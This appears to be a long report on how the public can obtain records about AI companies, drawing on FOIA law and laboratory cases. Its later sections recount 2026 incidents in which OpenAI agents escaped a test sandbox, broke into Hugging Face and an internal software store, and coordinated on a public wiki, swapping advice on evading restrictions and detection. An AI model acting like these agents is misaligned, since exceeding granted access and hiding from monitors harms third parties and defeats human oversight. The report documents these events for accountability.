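If the company has sent a copy of the report to a federal agency, that copy is an agency record under the Tax Analysts test, and anyone may request it. The dispute would then be over whether the business-information exemption applies. The company would argue that a report on a fault in its product is commercial and that it has always kept such reports private. The company would probably win on most of the document if the agency had promised secrecy, but the requester would have the better case if the agency had announced that it would publish accident reports.

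Before 2019, the company's reason for sending the report would also have mattered. If the law had required the report, the agency would have needed to show that disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm in order to withhold it, and bad publicity alone might not have been enough. Legislators can also remove the need for this argument by exempting a class of reports from disclosure, as Congress did for select agents and California did for reports under SB 53.

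### The same gap at private pathogen laboratories

A privately funded pathogen laboratory could refuse to release an accident report on the same grounds as a private AI company. The laboratory discovered in Reedley, California, shows how little authorities may know about private work with pathogens.

In December 2022, a city official noticed a garden hose sticking out of the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse, which turned out to contain an unlicensed laboratory. The CDC reported at least 20 infectious agents there, including HIV and tuberculosis, and a freezer labelled "Ebola", according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). The authorities have since linked the site to another laboratory at a house in Las Vegas.

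In May 2026 a court convicted the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, of conspiracy, of selling more than a million false COVID-19 tests, and of lying to the FDA. Reedley's city manager told ABC30 she was surprised that none of the charges concerned the pathogens. Zhu's lawyers have asked for a new trial, and KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the latest date for sentencing. State officials were still clearing out the building in November, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

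A records request would not have uncovered the Reedley laboratory, because nobody outside it knew there was anything to ask about. A wider records law would not have helped much either, since the laboratory's operator lied to the FDA and would probably not have answered a request from the public truthfully. Inspectors or a licensing system would have had a better chance of finding it.

A lawful company is a fairer comparison with an AI developer. If such a company worked with germs that are not select agents and took no NIH money, neither set of biosafety rules would require it to report an infected worker. Some other authority, such as a workplace-safety inspector, might learn of the infection, but the public would have no biosafety file to request.

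### Laws that reach private bodies

Some other legal systems extend the right to private companies. South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to information held by the state, and to information held privately if they need it "for the exercise or protection of any rights". The Promotion of Access to Information Act (2000) puts both rights into practice. It covers companies, partnerships and people who carry on a trade or profession, and requires them to publish a manual describing the kinds of records they keep, which gives requesters some idea of what to ask for.

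A person can request a record from a public body without giving a reason, but to request one from a company, they must identify a right and explain why the record is necessary to exercise or protect it. The company can refuse in order to protect trade secrets, privacy, safety or legal advice, among other things. But it must release the record if the public interest clearly outweighs the harm of disclosure and the record would reveal either a serious breach of the law or an imminent and serious risk to public safety or the environment.

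South African courts have sometimes enforced this right against large companies. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Appeal ordered the steelmaker ArcelorMittal to give an environmental group its master plan for dealing with pollution at one of its plants. The group relied on the constitutional right to a healthy environment. A widow lost her case against a private hospital in 2006. She had asked for a report on its nursing to help her decide whether to sue over her husband's death, but most of the judges held that she did not need it to bring her claim.

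A law like South Africa's would let some people in the United States request the imagined AI report. A business whose computers the model had entered could say that it needed the report to seek compensation. A journalist who only suspected that accidents were happening would find it harder to name a right that depended on seeing the report, and might have to rely on the public-safety clause. That clause applies most clearly to a present danger, so a company might avoid releasing the report by fixing the fault. The law would therefore help people who already knew of an accident more than people trying to discover one, as Hammond was for much of his work.

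Some US states treat a private organisation as public if it does the government's work. Connecticut's Supreme Court set out a "functional equivalence" test in 1980, in a case about Woodstock Academy, a privately run school that served as the local public high school. The court considered whether the organisation performed a government function, how much of its money came from the government, how far the government was involved in or regulated its work, and whether the government had created it. It ruled that the academy had to comply with the state's freedom-of-information law.

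Tennessee's Supreme Court adopted a similar test in 2002 and applied it to a non-profit that arranged childcare for the state and received nearly all its income from public funds. These tests stop governments from avoiding records laws by handing their work to a private body. They would not normally cover a frontier developer, which was founded privately and is funded mainly by investment and sales. They would be more likely to cover a contractor that ran official safety tests of AI models for a state.

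### Should records law extend to companies?

FOIA exists to let citizens monitor their government, so extending records law to private AI companies requires a different justification. The obvious one is that a company's accidents may harm people outside it, who cannot protect themselves or press for better rules if they never hear of those accidents. Customers and courts can respond to an accident only after learning that it happened, which weakens the objection that companies already face customers, regulators and lawsuits.

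Companies would object that requests would expose their trade secrets. An accident report might describe how a developer trains its models, and competitors could file requests too. Redaction can deal with much of this, as it does at public universities, and an account of why an alarm failed need not reveal a training method. The existing exemption is a bigger problem because it would protect too much. If Congress extended FOIA to companies and kept the Argus Leader test, companies could withhold almost any internal report simply because they had always kept it private. A useful law would have to restore something like the competitive-harm test. *More “Substantial Harm” Than Good* (Kirtley, Memmel and Anderson, 2020) discusses how to redraft the exemption.

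Security is a stronger objection to releasing AI records than to releasing some laboratory records. A university can redact which room holds its anthrax and still describe how a worker became infected. A description of an AI accident may itself be dangerous, because it could show others how to get round a safeguard. A company can often fix the fault first and publish afterwards, as software companies commonly do with security flaws. But some faults may have no quick fix, and somebody outside the company would need to check its claims. The CDC's habit of refusing requests about select agents shows how far an organisation can stretch a security exemption when few requesters can afford to sue.

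In the United States, companies could also challenge a disclosure law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. According to the Columbia Journalism Review study, two recent Supreme Court decisions have made state transparency laws harder to pass. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. That law made companies take a position on controversial subjects. A duty to hand over an existing report on a technical failure would be easier to defend, because courts have been more willing to accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a product or service. The outcome would be uncertain, though, especially for reports that mix facts with employees' opinions.

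The justices in Forsham were troubled that the work of finding and copying a grantee's records would fall largely on the grantee, even if the request went to an agency. A frontier developer generates enormous numbers of logs and messages, and a right to request any of them would invite the searches that Alberts feared. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by limiting the right to a few kinds of document, such as accident reports and safety-committee minutes, and by charging commercial requesters the full cost. The largest developers could afford to comply, and the law could exempt small companies that might not be able to.

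Employees may also write less down if they expect strangers to read it. The nuclear industry's reports depended on candid comments from staff, which is partly why the institute insisted on confidentiality. The evidence from laboratories is mixed, since accident reports rose after the Texas A&M case but some companies left the NIH register without releasing their minutes. A duty to disclose would therefore work better if companies could not opt out and the law also required them to record accidents.

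### Would publication work better than requests?

In *Freedom of Information Beyond the Freedom of Information Act* (2017), the law professor David Pozen questions FOIA's reliance on individual requests. He argues that answering them takes up officials' time and mainly benefits those with the money and knowledge to use the system, including many businesses. He also argues that FOIA subjects ordinary agencies to constant hostile scrutiny, while security agencies and private corporations largely escape it. He would rely more on laws that require organisations to publish important information without waiting for a request.

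Some of this criticism supports covering companies, since Pozen objects to a law that exposes regulators but not the businesses they regulate. The rest is an argument against simply copying FOIA. If people could request AI companies' records, competitors and their lawyers would probably be among the most active requesters, as businesses already are at several federal agencies. Requiring companies to publish records would reach everyone at once, including people who did not know what to ask for. It would also cost a company less than answering thousands of separate requests, and would not depend on groups as short-lived as the Sunshine Project.

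Publication is limited because somebody has to decide in advance what to publish, and the organisation writes the document knowing that outsiders will read it. A rule requiring Texas A&M to post its committee's minutes would not have revealed the Q fever tests, which Hammond learned of by requesting other records. Publication works better than requests for routine information that many people need, but worse for checking whether the published account is complete.

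A law for AI companies could use both without opening all their files. It could require a developer to publish a short notice of every serious accident, and then let anyone request the internal report behind a notice. The developer could delete parts of the report, subject to review by an independent official. This would work poorly if the developer published no notice of an accident, because a requester would have nothing to cite. The law would therefore have to let outsiders ask for all accident reports from a given period, as Hammond learned to do, and give someone the power to check a developer's claim that it had none.

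## Can the public get AI company information from the government or the courts?

AI companies do not have to answer public-records requests, so outsiders must look for information elsewhere, such as from federal agencies that hold records about the companies. Courts, congressional committees and securities law can also force a company to produce information, some of which becomes public. So far, these routes have revealed more about who runs the companies than about their accidents.

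### The lawsuit over the White House's review of AI models

In September 2026, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies under FOIA to obtain the rules the government uses to review new AI models before their release.

Those rules stem from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for deciding which models count as a "covered frontier model" and to draw up a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer would give the government up to 30 days' exclusive access to a covered model, and selected "trusted partners" could then use it before everyone else. The order also called for a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies would share news of software flaws. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called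 GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July in a short press release that named no participating company.

The government also used compulsion. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive, and access to the company's two most advanced models stopped worldwide. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. The government did not publish the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them.

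On 3 August an unnamed White House official told the news site Axios that the framework was finished. The official indicated that it was unclassified but said the government did not intend to "broadcast" it. Some AI companies had already seen it by then.

Protect Democracy sent its requests on 7 August to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the legal authority for both programmes, but not for the classified benchmarks. The group also requested faster treatment because new models were coming out every few weeks and each would go through a review the public could not examine.

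The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days, and the group appealed the next day, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a statement by one of the group's lawyers. An agency has ten days to decide whether to speed up a request, so the group could go to court before the ordinary deadline. When it sued on 1 September, none of the agencies had agreed to speed up processing or produced any records, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

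The draft order that Protect Democracy (2026) submitted to the court would have required the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and release the records by 30 September. The agencies would also have had to supply a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld document and gives the legal reason for withholding it. The group chose 30 September because a law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats was due to expire that day. Congress was deciding whether to renew it, and a senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be in difficulty without the law.

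More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked the White House, in a signed letter, to publish the framework, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### What the government released and withheld

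The Office of Science and Technology Policy sent the first records, totaling 132 pages, within two weeks of the lawsuit, and the group shared them with the AI commentator Gary Marcus. Officials had blacked out almost everything of substance. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages still showed that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

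The two sides then came to an agreement, and in a report to the court on 15 September, the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms companies received for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records showing the legal authority for both programmes. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration still refused to produce the key documents.

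The cyber director's office, answering for all four agencies, refused the request in a letter of 30 October. The letter said the agencies had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and were withholding every page. Protect Democracy posted the letter and its index online. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what the index lists.

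The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it under Exemption 1 (national security), Exemption 3 (material that another law keeps secret) and Exemption 5 (privileged communications within government). For Exemption 3, it relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the same law that had been due to expire.

The record on legal authority is a seven-page draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government withheld under Exemption 5. The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are e-mails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 for these. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and the government said it had derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office.

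Even an index of withheld documents reveals some information. The messages about partners date from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was already approving partners five weeks before it finished the framework. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although the group had asked for them. That could mean no written terms existed, or that the agencies' searches missed them.

### How strong are the government's reasons?

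The national-security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. Protect Democracy also points out that the executive order called for secrecy only about the benchmarks, and that companies had seen the framework. But the official may have been wrong, and the government can classify a document even after someone requests it, if a senior official takes personal responsibility. Judges are also usually reluctant to overrule the executive on national security.

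The other claims also have weaknesses. The 2015 law protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, but the framework appears to be a set of rules for reviewing models. Exemption 5 mainly protects advice given before a decision, and courts do not normally let an agency use it to withhold final rules it applies to outsiders. However, the government has also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which is broader and can protect a final document.

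The government has a better case for withholding the partners' names. If a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, a list of the organisations with early access to it would help anyone who wanted to steal it. Congress closed the register of select-agent laboratories for much the same reason. It is less clear how a thief would benefit from knowing how the government chooses its partners, yet according to the letter, the government could not reasonably release any part of the 60 pages.

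Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these reasons as of 6 November. The refusal came twelve weeks after the first request, which is quick by current standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government received a record 1.7 million requests in its last financial year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple one. Protect Democracy got its answer sooner because it could afford to sue, using its own lawyers and an outside firm, whereas the Sunshine Project had to let the CDC's refusals stand.

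If the group won completely, the public would learn how the government decides which models to review and who may use them first. It would not see any company's safety files, because the group did not ask for them. But if the framework requires developers to hand over test results or accident reports, later requesters would know that these documents exist and which agency holds them. They would still have to overcome the exemption for business information.

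### Test results that the government stopped publishing

An agency can also publish what it knows without waiting for a request. The main federal body for testing AI models, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

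On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, says that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials. The instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results within government.

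The pause was not complete, because on 17 July NIST (2026) released an evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model in the world when it was released. It rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of an OpenAI model from the previous December. Outsiders could test GLM-5.2 for themselves, but they cannot test the unreleased models of American companies, and the report did not disclose what CAISI had found in those.

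Members of both parties objected to the loss of information. In a letter to two White House officials on 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). In a letter to the commerce secretary on 13 August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked about CAISI's lack of a permanent leader and why it had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

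The letters do not seem to have changed much. On 8 November an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said the body had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress the center's findings, though others think being closer to the president might bring it more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In late November the news item on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page was still the July report on GLM-5.2.

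Publishing such results is normal for other products. The federal road-safety agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the results, according to the Associated Press report. A car maker cannot prevent this by refusing to cooperate, because the agency can buy the car. CAISSI, however, depends on developers for access to models before release, so a developer that didn't want publicity could decline to take part.

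An outsider could still request CAISI's unpublished reports, which are agency records. NIST describes the centre's evaluations as unclassified, which should make it harder to withhold all the reports on national-security grounds. But the reports probably contain information that companies supplied in confidence, and the agency could argue that unfinished reports are internal deliberations.

### Four ways to make a company disclose

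Some routes put pressure on the company itself. They differ in who can use them and in how soon the public sees anything.

| Route | Who can start it? | What triggers it? | How long does it take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State lawsuit | The state's attorney general | A suspected breach of state law | The complaint is usually public at once; internal documents may take years |
| Congressional demand | Any member by letter, but only a committee by subpoena | Any subject on which Congress could legislate | A reply may take days or weeks; a disputed subpoena can take years |
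| Private lawsuit | A person or company with a legal claim | An injury, a broken contract or a similar wrong | Usually months for the first exhibits, and longer for testimony |
| Securities filing | The company, because the law requires it | A public sale of shares, then regular reports and certain events | Weeks before the sale, then every quarter |

A member of the public cannot start any of these out of curiosity or concern alone. A journalist who suspects that an AI company has hidden an accident can ask an official to investigate, but the official does not have to agree.

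### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about four months after the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

The complaint was probably not the public's first source on the attack, because OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on 26 August and independent investigators had released their own account the same day. At this stage, the state adds only an accusation that OpenAI should have foreseen what happened. The complaint is one side's version, and OpenAI can dispute it.

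The lawsuit could reveal more because the state can demand documents that OpenAI chose not to publish. California's attorney general can subpoena a company's records even before suing. During a lawsuit, the state's lawyers can ask for internal messages and question employees under oath. They could look for earlier warnings about the test environment, for example, and find out who received them.

Most of this evidence does not automatically become public. The two sides usually exchange documents under a court order that keeps sensitive ones confidential, and the public sees a document only if someone files it with the court or uses it at trial. Even then, a company can ask the judge to seal it. A records request to the attorney general would probably fail, since California's public-records law exempts investigation files.

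Many cases also settle before trial, and the evidence may then stay private. But a state can insist on disclosure as part of the settlement. When Minnesota settled with the cigarette manufacturers in 1998, after almost four years of litigation, the companies had to make public millions of pages of internal documents, which showed what they had known about smoking. California could seek a similar term from OpenAI, although OpenAI would have a stronger security argument for keeping some documents private.

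### Demands from Congress

Any member of Congress can write to a company and ask for its records, but the company may refuse or answer selectively. In July 2024 five senators wrote to OpenAI after employees had raised concerns about its safety work and its restrictive contracts. The company replied within about ten days, describing its policies and promising, among other things, to devote a fifth of its computing resources to safety. Such a reply puts a company's promises on record so that outsiders can later check whether it kept them, but does not let them compare the promises with the company's internal files.

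A committee can go further and issue a subpoena. Many committees let the chair decide, so the majority party controls this power, and a minority member such as Khanna in 2026 could only ask. Committees can reject trade secrecy as a reason for refusing. If a company still refuses, the committee can ask the full chamber to hold it in contempt, but a criminal case then depends on whether the Justice Department is willing to prosecute.

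The public has no right to see the documents a committee receives, because Congress exempted itself from FOIA. A committee can publish a company's documents in a report, read them out at a hearing, or keep them private. Its members decide which parts to release, often for political reasons. Congress is therefore a powerful way to get information about an accident that has already attracted attention, but it works poorly for routine records that no politician has a reason to demand.

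### Exhibits from Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and now owns a competitor, sued the company in federal court in August 2024, accusing it of abandoning its purpose as a non-profit. Three months later, his lawyers filed e-mails in which the founders had argued about money and who should control the organisation.

More came out about a year later, when the testimony of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, became public in the court file. Sutskever described writing a 52-page memo to the board's independent directors in which he accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a pattern of lying. The directors then dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned to the job within days. The public had never had a full explanation of the dismissal.

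This evidence bears on safety because OpenAI's board was supposed to supervise the company on the public's behalf, and it could not do so if its chief executive misled it. But a memo from a colleague who wanted Altman removed does not prove that he misled the board. The exhibits also contain more about the company's leadership than about failures of its models, as one would expect in a dispute about a broken promise. Musk's lawyers looked for documents that would help him win and had no reason to compile a public list of accidents.

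A lawsuit by someone an AI system harmed would be more likely to produce accident records. If Hugging Face sued, for instance, it could ask for OpenAI's files on the attack, though it might prefer to settle privately.

### Anthropic's securities filing

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first file a document describing its business, finances, management and main risks, and investors can sue if the document is seriously misleading. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and the filing set out who controls the company in more detail than an outsider could have demanded. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (2026), a trust whose members may not directly hold the company's stock elects most of the board. The seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, through a single share.

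The filing matters for safety because it shows who could overrule a decision to delay a dangerous model. Ordinary shareholders could not, because the structure gives them almost no control. The filing is also an example of the compulsory publication that Pozen prefers to individual requests.

Securities law is less useful for finding out about accidents because it is meant to protect investors. A company has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a near-disaster that cost nothing might not qualify. Companies also tend to describe their risks in general terms, so a reader may learn that models could behave unexpectedly but not whether, or how often, they already have.

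A public company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors. The company can delay the report if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would threaten national security or public safety. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If a developer's model broke into another company's computers, as happened at Hugging Face, the developer might be able to argue that the rule did not apply. The victim would have to report the break-in only if it was a public company and judged the damage important to investors.

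## How did the public learn of AI incidents in 2026?

The two AI incidents that attracted the most attention in 2026 became public because outsiders found evidence of them. In July, Hugging Face discovered that somebody had broken into its servers. In late August, a small group of researchers found thousands of strange messages on a little-used German website. Both incidents were traced to OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to carry out long tasks with little human help. The first news did not come from a records request or a subpoena, and no US law required OpenAI to tell the public about either incident.

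### The Hugging Face break-in

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It intended the agents to work in a closed environment, but some got out and looked for the answers to the test. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published the first account of it, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The disclosure describes an autonomous AI system that entered part of the company's infrastructure, reached some internal data and took login credentials. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose AI model was responsible. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that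 the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated.

OpenAI did not know either. According to the technical report it published on 26 August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had been investigating the same event. It had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

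On 21 July, one day after linking its models to the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced that they had carried it out. It was frank about what the models had done but did not say when it had noticed the activity. It wrote only that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", so a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI caught its agents during the attack.

Four days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) corrected that impression. Citing people familiar with the investigation and Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, it reported that OpenAI had not noticed the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and called the FBI. The sources also described earlier warning signs. An agent had left notes explaining how to escape OpenAI's controls, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in some tests.

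An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any. The company's August report later confirmed the late discovery and described agents leaving one another notes. The claim about disconnected monitoring is still unsettled. The Democratic congressman Greg Casar wrote in a letter to OpenAI on 2 September that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied it (Casar, 2026).

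On 28 July an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, confirmed to reporters that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Modal customer's system, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The same day OpenAI updated its announcement to say that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. It did not name the services, and even the August report identifies one of the affected companies only as "Organization 1".

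In early August, OpenAI staff revealed at Black Hat, a security conference, that the company's AI agents had broken into its own systems before they reached Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI published its full report on 26 August. The same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, released a 91-page analysis whose scope OpenAI had limited, according to Fortune (2026).

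OpenAI's report showed that the company missed several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal software store until it stopped working, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

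### The messages on DseWiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade when AI agents began posting on it on 24 May. The agents were doing timed research tasks and used the site to share answers with one another, as well as advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions. Benton explains in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* that OpenAI had allowed these agents to read websites but had not meant them to write on any.

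A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and started deleting them. The agents made about 13,000 more edits in the week from 16 June, including backup copies of pages they expected the moderator to remove. These dates come from the researchers' report, as summarised in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). On 21 June somebody using OpenAI's San Francisco network browsed the site, and the editing stopped the next day, according to *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A last burst of edits followed on 1 and 2 July.

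The messages then stayed on the public web for about two months before anyone outside OpenAI worked out what they were. Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety non-profit called Nightingale, did so with three colleagues, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. The four, who call themselves the Nightingale Collective, had begun searching the internet for signs of other agents after the attack on Hugging Face. They asked an AI model which kinds of website such agents might be able to write on, then checked its suggestions, which included sites running the old software that DseWiki uses. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and put them online.

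The messages alone did not prove who was running the agents. About half of the usernames suggested a link with OpenAI ("OpenAIResearcher", for example), but anyone can choose such a name. Nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. Visits from OpenAI's own network were better evidence, but showed only that somebody there had looked at the site. The researchers could not see the agents' private reasoning, so they made educated guesses about some of what had happened, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

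On 4 September, Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter added information from inside the company in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, which combined the researchers' findings with accounts from two people familiar with the matter. The two said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Four people said some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers.

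OpenAI replied that it could not respond meaningfully to a report that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face, so a report on that attack would not have included it. In the reply that Reuters printed, OpenAI did not say when it found out.

The next day, 5 September, OpenAI confirmed in a post on X that the agents were its own. It said it had treated misalignment, behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend, "largely as a research question" to describe in its technical publications. It said it had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because the agents had compromised both companies' systems. OpenAI accepted that it needed to disclose more and promised a framework for doing so within weeks. It did not immediately answer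 when Satter asked what it had known and why it had waited for the Reuters story.

The evidence points to two different times when OpenAI might have learned of the messages. Visits from its network suggest that somebody at the company had found them by 21 June, while Reuters' sources say officials learned of them "weeks" before September. Both could be right if the people who found the messages did not tell senior staff. The leaders responsible for incidents had similarly missed the significance of the agents' earlier messages. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) points out that OpenAI's statement did not give a date. The European Commission had also received a report from OpenAI on the wiki but would not say when.

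### The search for more sites

Within hours of the report's publication, an independent German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. He and other volunteers shared their finds in an online group called Swarmchasers. By 10 September, the group said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

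*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes traces the agents left online. They made almost 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. A public page of visitor statistics at Vanderbilt University recorded tens of thousands of the agents' requests. The page also exposed somebody's access key for the FBI's crime-statistics service, which the agents had used to collect data that was already public.

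Most of the finds were a few posts each, and many had no independent confirmation. Volunteers could read what the agents had written but usually could not tell which company ran them. According to Axios, OpenAI had by then acknowledged only the German site.

Even so, these discoveries gave officials something specific to ask about. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI a list of questions that cited the Nightingale Collective's website. The office asked, among other things, whether METR and Redwood had received complete logs for the whole period of the agents' activity.

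### How long the public waited

The table compares the delay for four events, measured from the date in the second column unless the last column gives another starting point.

| Event | When OpenAI noticed | How the public learned | The public's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet without permission | Around 26 May | OpenAI's report of 26 August gave the date | About three months |
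| Agents take over OpenAI's internal software store | 5 July | OpenAI's conference talk in early August | About a month |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | Three days after the attack ended, and five more to learn whose agents they were |
| Agents post on DseWiki | Probably by 21 June | The Nightingale Collective and Reuters on 4 September | Nearly 11 weeks, or nearly 15 from the first post |

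The public heard soonest about the attack whose victim could detect it and was willing to publish. DseWiki's moderator also noticed something wrong within ten days, but had no obvious way to know that the unwanted posts came from an AI company's tests.

These waits are short compared with the year Texas A&M took to report its *Brucella* infection. Hammond had to rely on the university to release its documents, but the Nightingale Collective could read the agents' messages without anyone's permission because the agents had left them on a public website.

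### What outside traces cannot show

The company responsible for an incident cannot withhold evidence on other people's computers, which gives that evidence an advantage over records an institution holds. Hugging Face had its own log of the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have identified the attacker even if OpenAI had said nothing. Outsiders could also check the researchers' work on DseWiki against the published posts without relying on OpenAI's account.

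But such evidence covers only what happened outside the company. The wiki's edit history could not show who at OpenAI had read the messages, whether they had told their managers, or what the managers had decided. Hammond's requests produced e-mails about such internal discussions at Texas A&M. For DseWiki, the public had only accounts from anonymous sources, which OpenAI partly contradicted, and a company statement that left out the dates.

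When an incident stays inside a company, researchers can find no evidence of it on public websites. The clearest example is the takeover of OpenAI's software store, an important internal system, which began on 26 June. Agents gained administrator control of the system and put it out of action. OpenAI's staff discovered the takeover on 5 July and investigated it themselves. OpenAI informed the software's maker, which had to fix the flaw, but the public heard about the incident a month later, when the company was already explaining the Hugging Face attack. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have published the story if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

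If OpenAI were a state university, someone who asked for documents on all security incidents since May might have obtained records of the 27 June alert and the 5 July investigation. As a private company, OpenAI could decline such a request.

Outside traces may also become harder to find. Volunteers found the new sites partly because agents had reused distinctive names and phrases, and many had mentioned OpenAI. Some messages on DseWiki discussed how to avoid detection. Agents that posted less, or in places that do not keep a public history, could easily have escaped notice.

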